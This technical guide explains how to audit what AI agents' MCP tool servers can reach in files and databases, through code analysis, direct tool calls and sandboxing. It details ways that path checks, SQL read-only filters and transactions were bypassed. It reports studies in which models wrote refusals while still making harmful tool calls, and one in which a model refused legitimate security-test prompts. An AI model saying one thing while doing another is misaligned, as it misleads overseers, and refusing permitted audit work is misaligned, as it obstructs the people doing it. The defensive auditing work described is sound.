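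Next, the auditor finds out what each credential allows. This involves printing the role's permissions for a database, listing the token's scopes for an online service, and checking the operating-system account and any folders named at launch for a local server. The auditor should read these from the live system, because they may have changed since the deployment documents were written.

Reading the grants is harmless and shows even access that no one has used. In the shop, the auditor gets 52 pairs from the role's permissions in a few minutes, while finding them all by calling the tool would take a long time. However, the list of permissions omits the stored function that deletes payment records and any limits in the server's code, so the auditor has to read that code next.

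### The server's code

Static analysis means examining code without running it. A person can do this for a small server by reading the code. A careful reader of the fixed-query version of the refund tool can establish that no argument produces a fourth query, which no number of test calls could prove.

For larger servers, programs can treat a tool's arguments as untrusted and follow them through the code to see whether they reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or querying a database. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser that does this for Python and also looks for exposed credentials and reads MCP configuration files. On a benchmark with 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while the general-purpose analysers Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11 respectively. Over half of the 42 concerned credentials or MCP configurations,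 which general-purpose analysers mostly don't check. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, so the analyser may do less well elsewhere.

Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If the refund tool's handler passes its SQL to a helper function that runs it, the analyser can lose track of the data. It checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by searching for text patterns. The six false alarms all came from configuration rules that flagged safe settings. These errors are hard to avoid because a rule can recognise that a folder is broad, but whether it is too broad depends on the job.

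Combining code analysis with a test run removes most false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces arguments to dangerous operations, identifies the tool responsible, and then has an agent call that tool on an instrumented copy of the server. It counts a vulnerability only if the test run produces an observable effect. VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others that experts had judged free of such flaws. A Cisco scanner working from tool descriptions missed 95 and wrongly flagged 32.

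VIPER-MCP's miss rate of 7.7% (10 of 130 vulnerable servers) is misleadingly low, because the system had itself discovered 67 of those servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't model, so all 10 are presumably among the 63 servers whose flaws were already public. The miss rate on these independent cases is therefore about 16%.

A more basic limitation for a scope audit is that Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to perform privileged operations, because a command tool, for example, is meant to run commands. The refund assistant's original tool accepts any SQL by design, so it would pass despite having 50 pairs of excess access.

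Language models can also review code, but their alerts need checking. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at the security vendor Trend, had a Gemini-based agent examine more than 19,000 repositories. It flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass kept about 15,000. From a random sample of 2,287, a third pass by another model kept 438, and manual review confirmed 93 of those, or about 4% of the sample. Current models would probably do better. Some of the rejected alerts would still interest a scope auditor. In several, the agent had reported an SQL injection that allowed writes to a database, and the reviewers dismissed it because the code already permitted those writes. Such writes are excess access if the owner meant the tool only to read.

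### Calling the tool directly

A dynamic test calls the running tool with chosen arguments and records the effects. If the call succeeds, the access is reachable in that deployment. A failed call is much weaker evidence that the access is unreachable, because a different argument might have worked. Sun and colleagues also tested a scanner that probes running servers without reading their code. It missed 83 of the 130 vulnerable servers, often because its probes never reached the vulnerable function. This is a good reason to read the code before testing.

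The text a tool returns is an incomplete record of its effects. A monitor on the server's machine can record the files the server opens, the processes it starts and the connections it makes. The monitor will show that the refund server contacted the database, but not necessarily which table changed, so the auditor also needs the database's log. For online services, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that runs real MCP servers and intercepts their outgoing requests, including the parameters.

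The auditor should send the `tools/call` message from a test client as well as asking the agent to make the call. If the auditor asks the refund assistant for the payroll and the model declines, no query reaches the database, so the auditor doesn't learn what it would return. The database might return every salary to the same model after a successful prompt injection, or to a later model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* therefore recommends testing the validation of tool calls independently of the language model.

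A model's written refusal isn't good evidence of what it will do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in plain chat, then matched versions with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful calls that went through had a written refusal in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of 266 written refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came with a forbidden call. Newer models may be more consistent, but direct calls are still needed because a refusal leaves the backend untested, even if the model always acts on it.

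Models also alter arguments. Sun and colleagues found that agents tidied up odd-looking values before sending them, and in one case the agent forwarded the test value intact only after several rounds of rewording. An auditor who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a vulnerable tool as safe. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the test prompts, it refused so often that the system triggered almost none of the known vulnerabilities.

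Direct calls can also overstate access, because a call sent straight to the server bypasses any policy engine that checks the model's calls on the way there. The auditor should first send the test call at the point where the model's output would enter, then repeat it at the server to see what the tool could reach if the policy engine failed.

Successful tests give a lower limit for reachable access. The grants and the code, read together, give an upper one:

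Confirmed ⊆ Reachable ⊆ Not ruled out.

Suppose the shop's auditor reads all 40 tables, makes 2 of the 12 updates and triggers the deletion, all on a copy of the database. That confirms 43 of the 53 pairs. The role permits the other ten updates and nothing in the code blocks them, so the auditor should report them as granted but untested. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly tells testers to list what they did not test, because it counts gaps in coverage as findings.

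### A combined tool: mcp-sec-audit

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that combines static and dynamic evidence. Its static part searches Python code and tool metadata for keywords and patterns that a rulebook links to capabilities. For example, `subprocess.run` indicates that a server can execute commands, and opening a file in write mode indicates that it can write files.

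The dynamic part starts the server in an isolated Docker container. A fuzzer, which is a program that generates test inputs, sends hostile arguments to the tools. Meanwhile a monitor based on eBPF, a Linux facility for observing the operating system's kernel, records system calls, file activity and network connections. The program then computes a risk score,

Score = Σ w_c · p_c,

where p_c is its confidence that the server has capability c and w_c is the weight of that capability. It converts the score into a level from low to critical.

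Huang, Huang and Milani Fard ran both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Dynamic analysis detected all nine. Static analysis detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because the static analyser cannot read JavaScript source code. The gap between the two results is therefore not evidence of a general weakness in static analysis.

The nine-out-of-nine result is also hard to interpret, because the experiment had no benign servers and a program that flagged everything would have achieved the same result. Something like this may have happened, since five of the JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7 although their flaws had little in common. Two were open to indirect prompt injection, one had malicious tools, one imitated another server's name and one used outdated packages. A kernel monitor cannot observe an imitated name. The monitor most likely recorded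 activity common to all five, perhaps from starting the JavaScript runtime, and a harmless JavaScript server might have scored 60.7 too. Benign controls like those Sun and colleagues used would settle the question. The paper also contains an arithmetic error, giving the average rise from static to dynamic score as 36.2 points when the nine differences it lists average 52.2.

In another experiment, the static part examined 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of tools whose descriptions contain malicious instructions. The program detected 367 of them, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, which excludes the 124 samples whose metadata had no explicit capability indicators. Since the rules work by looking for such indicators, the 100% means little more than that the program finds the words it searches for when they are present. The program also rated 92.3% of the samples low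 risk and the rest medium, even though all of them came from a benchmark of attacks. The paper suggests blocking new code when the risk level is critical, but that rule would have let every sample through.

mcp-sec-audit is still useful to an auditor because it quickly lists capabilities, with recorded evidence for those found at runtime. But it has no information about intended access. In one of the paper's scenarios, it flags a server built to read local reports as high-risk because the server can read files. The auditor therefore has to compare the list with the register.

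### Measurements of live servers

Padilla's survey is the largest attempt to test tools on live servers. He looked for candidate servers in eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries, internet-wide scanners and MCP directories. Over four runs in July 2026, he confirmed 640 distinct servers by completing the protocol's opening handshake with each. He then ran his testing framework, Corvus, on 414 of them. The other 226 rejected the probes, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. After checking the strongest results by hand, he filed 68 vulnerabilities.

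Padilla's finding that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth largely reflects how he chose them. He states that he tested only servers with no authentication requirement, and he excluded those that answered the handshake with an authentication error. Such a sample would contain few OAuth servers even if they were common in the wider population. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, classified 7,973 live servers and found that 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 40.55% had no authentication, so about 70% did not use OAuth. A server without OAuth may still restrict access. In the one run where Padilla counted servers that accepted tool calls without any credential, he found 106 among 464 confirmed servers.

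Padilla also reports 687 tool instances that offer shell execution, the ability to run operating-system commands. He counted them across all 640 servers, largely from tool names and descriptions, and sent no commands beyond harmless probes. The figure therefore describes declared access, and a command tool in an empty container can reach very little. One server can also contribute many tools to the count.

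Padilla acknowledges several limitations. The survey excludes local servers, which may be the majority. He cannot say how the 226 untested servers differ from the rest, and he has not measured how often Corvus's modules are right. He did the manual checks alone, which could have introduced confirmation bias. Many individual findings may be impossible to repeat, since 193 of the 464 servers in the third run had disappeared three days later.

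Studies of registries and code repositories cover far more servers, including local ones, as the table shows.

| Study | What it examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | Calls to running servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Handshakes and authentication checks | 40.55% without authentication |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers in six registries | Analysis of listings, metadata and code | 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities |
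| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Code analysis, then test runs | 106 confirmed new vulnerabilities |

These results can't be combined into a single rate because Sun and colleagues looked for three kinds of flaw and required an observed effect, while Padilla covered nine categories. Scanner alerts are less reliable still. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) report that existing scanners rate 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts they checked by hand were correct.

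Static studies also miss whatever depends on the deployment. Padilla found a document-processing server that would fetch any address it was given, and the timing of its replies indicated that it could contact its cloud provider's internal metadata service, which can hold credentials. Reading the code could establish that the tool accepted any address, but what it could reach depended on where the operator ran it. None of these researchers could measure excess access, because they had no record of what each owner intended. A company auditing its own tools has the code, the credentials and the owner's decision about access, so it can assess excess access on a few servers much better than any survey can on thousands.

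### Testing safely

To confirm that a tool can delete payment records, an auditor has to delete some. Auditors should therefore do most of this testing on a copy of production with the same server version, launch configuration, permissions, table structure and stored functions, but with invented data and separate credentials. They should record any remaining differences. The copy also needs its own network limits, because a copied configuration may still contain the address of the real payment provider or mail server, and a test refund could then pay out real money.

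To test what a tool can read, the auditor can plant markers in the data. In the shop, a marker could be an invented employee in the payroll table whose name appears nowhere else. If the refund tool returns that name, the auditor has proved that the tool can read payroll, and has done so without seeing anyone's salary. *My Credentials, Please* tested file tools on the same principle, using fake credentials instead of real secrets and resetting the installation between cases.

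Each session should begin with a call that the tool is meant to handle, such as looking up an order. If that call fails, a failed payroll query may only mean that the server is down. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises checking that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them.

Writes should be reversible. The auditor can create a test order, change it through the tool and restore it, but restoring the row may not undo side effects such as a sent email or an updated stock count. It is safer to take a snapshot of the whole copy before the test and return to it afterwards. If a test has to run in production, it should only read a planted marker, unless the owner has approved a specific write and a way to reverse it.

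Before using any of these methods, the auditor needs written authorisation that names the systems, the permitted operations, the dates and a person who can stop the test. The tool's owner often can't authorise the whole test. The head of customer support may own the refund assistant, but someone else is responsible for the database, and a remote server may belong to another company. Without the operator's permission, an auditor should do much less. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) describes surveying other people's servers without calling any tools, opening at most three connections at once and waiting a second between requests to the same server.

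After testing, the auditor removes the markers and revokes the test credentials, because a forgotten test account with the production role's permissions would be excess access.

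## File system access

Local servers run under their user's account, so even the refund assistant's database server, when run on a developer's laptop, could open the developer's documents, saved passwords and SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines).

### Why a local server has its user's file permissions

Each time a local server tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the user's account may open it. The check doesn't consider which tool call led to the request, or whether there was one. Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority because it comes from who started the process, not from a grant for a particular request. The Model Context Protocol project warns users of its sample file server that the server can perform any file operation they could perform manually. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*,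 write that tools often have more ambient authority than they need. They don't measure how often, but excess authority is almost inevitable for local servers unless someone restricts it.

Suppose a user runs a notes server and approves a call to read `refund-policy.md`. The approval lets the client send one message to the server but doesn't change the server process's permissions. If the server's code opens a different file, perhaps because `refund-policy.md` is a link to it, the operating system will allow it. The user can refuse a call with a suspicious path, but the approval prompt doesn't show what the code will do with a path that looks harmless.

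A sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process, can prevent this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that clients launch local servers with restricted file access, but doesn't require it. Some products confine the agent but not its tool servers. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands and is off by default. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. Docker's *MCP gateway* describes an agent running in an isolated environment while the local servers it calls run on the host machine. The code editor VS Code can sandbox local servers, but users have to turn this on for each server and can't use it on Windows, according to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*. If an owner says the sandbox is on, the auditor should therefore ask which processes it covers.

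### Filesystem capability laundering

Huang and colleagues use the term "filesystem capability laundering" for a tool that reaches files under cover of a harmless-looking contract. They give three conditions for it:

1. The tool has an effect on files that its contract and deployment don't justify.
2. An attacker can choose the target file by influencing the arguments that the model passes.
3. The call goes through, and no other control limits its effect.

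A scope audit needs only the first condition.

Proving that a particular tool meets the conditions requires an example, which Huang and colleagues call a disclosure witness. It consists of an argument a* and a file f* such that

(f*, read) ∈ E(t, a*) \ B(t; d), and the contents of f* appear verbatim in R(t, a*),

where R is the tool's response and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. In words, the call reads a file outside the boundary and returns its text. This is a demanding standard. A tool that opens a private file and reports only the number of lines has read something it shouldn't have, but it produces no witness. A test based on witnesses will miss such reads, though when it does find a witness, the fake secret in the response leaves little doubt that the tool reached the file.

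### From 21,097 servers to the test candidates

The MCP-FSD study began with listings from nine registries and narrowed them in stages.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Catalogued listings | 21,097 |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers that started, listed their tools and went through triage | 4,806 |
| Servers for which static analysis gave results | 4,292 |
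| Servers with at least one potential flaw in their code | 2,818 |

The servers that remained aren't a random sample of the catalogue. The researchers successfully started 86.3% of the Python servers they tried, but only 11.9% of the Rust servers. Python and Node, which runs JavaScript, account for 97% of the remaining servers, and a single registry supplied 84% of the successful starts. The results therefore describe local, open-source servers that an outsider can get running, which probably excludes most servers that companies write for themselves.

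In the triage, a language model read each server's list of tools, sorted the server into functional categories and noted whether it could handle files. It found file capabilities in 2,131 servers. Of these, 787 (16.4% of all servers triaged) had no file-system label. Huang and colleagues treat this figure as a screening signal, not a violation rate. For example, a server that gives an agent long-term memory may save the memories to disk, as its owner intends. The figure also excludes every server with a file-system label, although such servers can also reach beyond their permitted folders. Nobody has measured how accurate the labels are.

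Static analysis then found 10,304 potential flaws in the 2,818 servers. Missing path checks made up 36.4% of them. Another 61.6% involved checks that could apparently be bypassed, including some web address problems that don't disclose local files. These counts don't give a violation rate either, because the flaws are unconfirmed and one repository can contain many of them.

The researchers selected flaws as candidates for testing if they were in an MCP tool with a path argument, the server could run locally, and the response might plausibly contain a file's text. They don't report how many candidates they tested, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the number of confirmed cases.

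### The three-case test

For each candidate, MCP-FSD places a harmless file inside the boundary it has inferred for the tool and a fake credential outside it. A language model proposes arguments to reach the fake credential and revises them based on the responses until one works or the attempts run out. The system then runs three cases.

| Case | Request | Sandbox | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
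| 1 | Out-of-scope file | No | The response contains the fake credential |
| 2 | Legitimate file | Yes | The call succeeds, and the sandbox denies nothing |
| 3 | Same request as case 1 | Yes | The response doesn't contain the fake credential |

Case 1 shows that the tool can reach and return a file outside the boundary. Case 2 shows that the tool can still do at least one legitimate task when the sandbox enforces that boundary. Case 3 shows that the sandbox stops the disclosure from case 1. Without case 2, a sandbox that crashed the server would look like a success in case 3. In case 3, some servers returned an explicit denial and others returned nothing useful. Huang and colleagues note that an empty response doesn't identify which operation the sandbox blocked.

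None of the cases tests whether the inferred boundary is correct, so an auditor with a signed register should run the same test against the boundary the owner approved.

### The 150 confirmed instances

MCP-FSD confirmed 150 instances. Each is one tool tested under one policy, so a server can account for several. In 136 instances, an exact match for the fake credential appeared in case 1 but not in case 3. The other 14 relied on different evidence, such as a file the call had written.

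Only 38 of the 150 got around an explicit path check. The other 112 presumably had no check, although most of the static findings were about faulty checks. An auditor short of time should probably look first for tools that don't check paths at all.

A plain path was enough in 144 instances. In the other six, the tool accepted the request only when the path was inside a valid document of the kind it processes, such as a Word file. All six were among the 38 with an explicit check. An auditor who sent these tools a plain path would see an error from the document parser and might wrongly record the file as inaccessible.

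Huang and colleagues conclude that operating-system confinement reliably enforces the boundary without disrupting legitimate use. The 150 instances can't establish how reliable it is, because an instance counted only if it passed cases 2 and 3, which would have excluded any tool that the sandbox broke or failed to contain. The results do show that confinement can work for a wide range of tools.

The researchers disclosed 13 findings to maintainers. Their paper is inconsistent about whether these include two catalogued flaws in Anthropic's Git server. The researchers prioritized cases where the code's own limit failed or the project publicly promised a narrow scope, so the 13 aren't typical of the 150. The maintainers have patched the Git flaws, but fixes for the other findings were still pending when the study closed.

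The study hardly tested writes. In one case, the server mcp-architect used a project identifier from the caller as part of a storage path without checking where the path led. The researchers got it to write a harmless marker file outside its storage folder, and the sandbox blocked the same call. They found this by examining the disk, because the response didn't have to reveal it. They didn't search systematically for unauthorised changes or deletions, which could do more harm than a disclosure. They also didn't search for chains of two tools that each stay within their own boundary but together exceed it. They could miss any flaw that depends on conditions their test installation lacked.

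### Missing checks in the Git server

The best-documented cases come from a Git server among MCP's reference implementations, the sample servers that show developers how to use the protocol. The server lets an agent work on Git repositories, which hold the history of a project's files. CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists several flaws in this server, including three missing path checks.

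CVE-2025-68143 concerns `git_init`, a tool that created new repositories. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), it accepted any folder the server process could access, without validating the location. The folder then became available to the server's other tools. If it held private keys, those tools could display them without leaving the repository, so a check that the tools stayed inside the repository would have passed. The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25.

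Huang and colleagues take the intended boundary to be the user's workspace, in which case a check on the location would have been enough. MITRE, however, records that the maintainers intended the server only for existing repositories, which makes `git_init` as a whole excess functionality and explains why they removed it. A team that relied on `git_init` to start projects in its workspace might have preferred the check.

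The server affected by CVE-2025-68145 had a `--repository` setting that users could start it with to restrict it to one repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the server didn't check whether later calls named that repository, so they could operate on any other repository the server could access. The setting was strong evidence of the boundary the user intended, but the server didn't enforce it. Version 2025.12.17 added the check.

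CVE-2026-27735 is a flaw in `git_add`, which was meant to stage only files inside the repository but didn't check where they were. MITRE's *mcp-server-git* (2026) traces the problem to a programming library that accepted relative paths leading outside the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) adds that a later commit and push could have sent such files to another machine. Since version 2026.1.14, the server has staged files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the repository. The December version therefore checked which repository a call named but not which files `git_add` staged.

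MCP-FSD ran the full three-case test on `git_add` and confirmed the flaw. It identified the `git_init` flaw only by static analysis, and the official advisory credits Yarden Porat with the initial report. The `git_add` test needed two calls because staging returns only an acknowledgement. The file's contents appear when a second tool displays the staged changes. An auditor who called `git_add` alone would have seen no disclosure in its response, although the server had already copied the outside file into the repository's records.

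### Failed checks in the Filesystem server

Another reference implementation, the Filesystem server, had path checks from the start. The user lists the permitted folders at launch, and the server is supposed to refuse access to everything else. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cymulate found two ways the checks failed.

In CVE-2025-53110, the server compared paths as text. If the permitted folder was `/data/notes`, the server would also accept `/data/notes-private`, because the second path begins with the same characters as the first. The maintainers fixed the comparison in versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

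CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, small files that point to another file or folder. A link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, and GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access to unintended files through such links. The server tried to find out where a link led, but according to Cybersecurity News' *Anthropic's MCP Server Vulnerability*, when that step produced an error, the error-handling code could let the request through. Cymulate considers this the more serious flaw because it could allow an attacker to escape the permitted folders completely and perhaps run code. The same two versions fixed it.

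Developers of other software have made the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues cite advisories about prefix comparison and link following in Claude Code's own file handling. An auditor who finds a path check in the code therefore has to test whether it works.

### Comparing the remedies

A sound path check resolves the requested path to its real location, following any links, then checks whether that location is inside the permitted folder. The December fix to the Git server works this way. Path checks are precise, since each tool and even each call can have its own boundary, and they work on every operating system. But a developer has to apply them to every argument that can name a file, including paths inside documents and paths passed to a library. Also, if another program replaces a file with a link after the check but before the server opens it, the server will open a file it never checked.

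Huang and colleagues found that MCP's TypeScript SDK has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a folder, so developers write their own. Files from Node projects accounted for 57% to 63% of findings in each category of faulty check, while Python files accounted for 53.8% of the missing checks. The researchers suggest a standard containment function for TypeScript and default lists of permitted folders for Python.

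The proposed `fs_scope` field for MCP would let a user see, before approving `git_add`, that the tool requests write access only to the workspace. Something would still have to enforce that limit. Roots never had such enforcement, and Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* confirms that the software kit doesn't enforce them in either the client or the server. If clients only displayed `fs_scope`, someone would still have to check the declaration against the code.

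Operating-system confinement can enforce a boundary even when the server's code is wrong. It applies to the file the process actually tries to open, so it also covers libraries, links and arguments that the developer forgot to check. Its main weakness is that it normally applies to a whole process. If a notes server has one tool that reads notes and another that exports them to a downloads folder, the sandbox must allow both folders, so the reading tool can also reach the downloads. Confinement also cannot protect a password file left inside a permitted folder.

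Default settings can weaken confinement further. VS Code's format lists the folders a server may write to, but for reads it lists only the folders to deny. Anything the owner doesn't deny presumably stays readable, and the sample configuration explicitly blocks the folder of SSH keys. Anthropic has described a similar default for Claude Code's shell sandbox, which limits writes to the working folder but allows reads across nearly the whole computer. VS Code also approves tool calls automatically once a server's sandbox is on, so an owner who turned it on without adding read rules could see no prompts while the server could still read most private files.

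For most local servers, the owner should use confinement to limit which files the whole server can reach, and path checks to set narrower limits for individual tools. If only one is possible, confinement is usually better, because it doesn't depend on finding every mistake in the server's code. Claude Code users can confine their MCP servers by running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests.

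### A procedure for auditing file access

The auditor should work on a copy of the deployment and have the register's entry for each tool at hand. Files that an agent can reach by submitting its own code need separate tests.

1. Record the account that runs the server, its launch settings and any sandbox rules. Confirm that the sandbox is really active by having the server itself attempt a harmless write that the rules forbid. Claude Code, for example, runs commands without its sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start.
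2. To test reads, plant one marker inside the permitted folder and others outside it, including one in a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name. Request the inside marker first, then the others through every argument that can name a file, including lists and documents. Monitor which files the process opens, and call any related tool that might display what an earlier call has stored.
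3. To test writes, ask the tool to create, change and delete harmless files on both sides of the boundary. Inspect the disk after each call.
4. To test links, place a link inside the permitted folder that points to a marker outside it, and try to read and write through the link. Find out whether any tool can create links of its own. Tests rarely catch the timing problem, so look for it in the code.
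5. List the mounted folders, which are folders from another disk, a network drive or the host machine that appear among the server's own files. Docker warns that a container can reach any host files made available to it, so a mount of the user's home folder can undo most of the container's protection. Plant a marker in each mounted folder, and check that the server can't write to those it should only read.
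6. After any fix, repeat the out-of-scope requests that succeeded, along with the legitimate ones. The first group should now fail, and the second should still work.

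## Database access

A local file server normally inherits all of its user's permissions, but a database tool logs in under a role, which the owner can restrict to what the job needs. The tool's access then depends on the role's permissions, the SQL the server accepts, and the database's rules, such as stored functions that extend a role's powers and row policies that hide some records from it.

### Four places to enforce "read-only"

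Owners often want an agent to read a database without changing it. A product that offers read-only access may rely on the tool's description, a filter that inspects the SQL text, a read-only transaction or the database role itself. A transaction is a group of statements that the database completes or cancels as a unit. In a read-only transaction, the database refuses most changes.

The shop's refund tool has a role that can update 12 database tables and call the stored function that deletes payment records. The table shows whether each kind of enforcement would prevent these changes on its own.

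| Enforcement | The 12 updates | The deletion through the stored function | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Doesn't prevent them | Doesn't prevent it | The database never receives the description |
| Filter on the SQL text | Prevents them if it recognises every form of write | Usually doesn't prevent it | The filter misses a harmful statement or misreads the text |
| Read-only transaction | Prevents them while it lasts | Prevents it while it lasts | The submitted SQL ends the transaction |
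| Role without write grants | Prevents them | Doesn't prevent it if the role can still call the function | The role gets permissions by another route |

A SELECT statement normally reads data, but it can also call a function that deletes data. A filter that allows SELECT statements therefore usually allows the deletion. If the function runs with the administrator's rights, a role with only read grants can trigger it too. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a read-only transaction would block the deletion regardless of whose rights the function uses. An owner who wants read-only access should combine a restricted role with a read-only transaction.

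A tool's reassuring name is no more reliable than a reassuring description, such as the one that promised to run queries "safely" on a salaries database. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes a tool called `run_sql_readonly` in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases. The tool's filter rejected a fixed list of phrases and accepted other text that began with an allowed keyword. The connection permitted several statements in one call, so a harmful statement could follow a harmless one. Sawicki used the tool to rename a table on three official releases before version 4.0.9 fixed the flaw.

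Other developers have made similar mistakes. The security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three projects. The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, checked only the first part of a query. The one for Apache Pinot checked only that a query began with SELECT, so a caller could read any table. Filters that analyse the structure of a query can also fail. According to *CVE-2026-85620* in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the "restricted mode" of Postgres MCP Pro checked function names in only some parts of a query, so the tool could read files on the database's machine. A list of table permissions would not show this access.

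A filter has to interpret SQL exactly as the database does, which proved difficult for the AI assistant in pgAdmin, an administration program for PostgreSQL. According to *CVE-2026-12045 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the assistant ran the model's SQL inside a read-only transaction, which the SQL itself could end. In June 2026 the developers added a filter that accepted only a single statement beginning with a keyword for reading data, but they had to fix it again by the end of July. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) reports that the filter and PostgreSQL used different rules for where a quoted string ended, so the database could run four statements where the filter had counted one. The first attempt at the second fix relied on a driver option that had no effect under pgAdmin's default settings. Version 9.17 made PostgreSQL itself reject anything but a single statement.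 An auditor should therefore repeat the test on the deployed configuration after a fix, even if the release notes describe the problem as solved.

### The reference PostgreSQL server

Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server for MCP was meant to let an agent list tables, inspect their structure and run queries, but not change anything. It ran the submitted SQL in a read-only transaction, which it then rolled back. However, its database library accepted several statements in one string. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) demonstrates that the SQL could close the transaction and then do whatever the database role permitted, including deleting every table. The server had this weakness from its first release in November 2024.

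A researcher reported the problem eight days after the release, and a Datadog engineer independently reported it and supplied a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed its own version of the server within days. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the server on 29 May, but didn't publish a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the unpatched package about 21,000 times a week. An auditor who compared the installed version with the latest published one would have found them identical and might have concluded that the server was safe.

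The patch makes the database accept only one statement per call and closes the connection afterwards. Closing the connection matters because the server reused connections, so settings from one call could persist into the next. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could set a one-millisecond time limit that made other callers' queries fail. Using a role without write grants doesn't prevent this, since changing such a setting requires no table permissions.

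The database role usually determines how much damage a failure can do. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed that the filter in its PostgreSQL server for MCP used an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary whatever SQL it receives. A second bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), supports that advice. It describes a flaw that could let the same server run operating-system commands in its default read-only mode, but only if the role was a superuser, which has every permission, or had a specific right to run programs.

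AWS also recommends making transactions read-only by default for the role. This helps guard against mistakes, but PostgreSQL lets a session change that default, so the owner still has to remove the write grants. Even if the default stays in place, a read-only transaction doesn't prevent all writes to disk, according to the PostgreSQL manual page *SET TRANSACTION*. No form of read-only access limits what the tool can read. In the shop, it would leave 37 of the 50 excess pairs in place, including the payroll.

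### Finding the shop's numbers

The 3 comes from the owner's register. For the 52, the auditor needs the role's effective permissions, including those it inherits. A PostgreSQL role can belong to other roles, and it also receives any permissions granted to `PUBLIC`, a built-in group that contains every role. Suppose the refund tool's role has 25 reads and 12 updates granted directly and inherits another 15 reads from a reporting role. An auditor who listed only the direct grants would count 37 pairs. PostgreSQL's function `has_table_privilege` takes a role, a table and an operation, and returns whether the role has that permission, directly or by inheritance. With 40 tables and four basic operations (read, insert, update and delete), the auditor makes 160 checks, and 52 of them return true.

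This count can still miss permissions granted on single columns, which require a separate check. It can also miss permissions that the tool's role doesn't inherit automatically but can gain by switching to another role. The auditor should list every role that the tool's role can switch to and repeat the checks for each. In the shop, neither column grants nor role switching adds any permissions.

The 53rd pair comes from the stored function. In PostgreSQL, a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's rights, and by default every role can call a new function. The auditor lists the `SECURITY DEFINER` functions that the role can call, reads their code and adds any operation that isn't already among the 52. In this case, the added operation is the deletion.

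The auditor should also check views, which are stored queries that other queries can treat as tables. PostgreSQL normally reads a view's underlying tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so a role with no permission on the payroll table could still read salaries through a view. The auditor should read the triggers too. These are functions that the database runs automatically when data changes, so an update to one table may change another.

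The count of 2 tables read comes from the query log, which has to be turned on because PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary statements by default. Other programs may use the refund tool's role, and their queries appear in the log under the same name. The auditor has to match the log with the tool server's own record of calls to find that the assistant read only orders and payments.

Reducing the shared role to three reads could also break another program that needs one of the 12 updates, so it is safer to create a new role for the refund tool and review the old one separately. The new role should have the three reads and no right to call the stored function. If that right comes from `PUBLIC`, the administrator has to revoke it there and grant it back to the roles that need it, because revoking it from the new role alone has no effect. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent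 security to code execution* reports that the security vendor Noma describes a permanent service account with broad access as the common failure and recommends credentials that belong to one user and expire.

### Row-level security and the Supabase demonstration

The shop's register allows the assistant to see only the orders and payments of the customer in the conversation. Row-level security can express this limit, which table permissions can't. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, for example that the customer number on an order must match the current customer's, and the database applies it to every query by a role subject to the policy.

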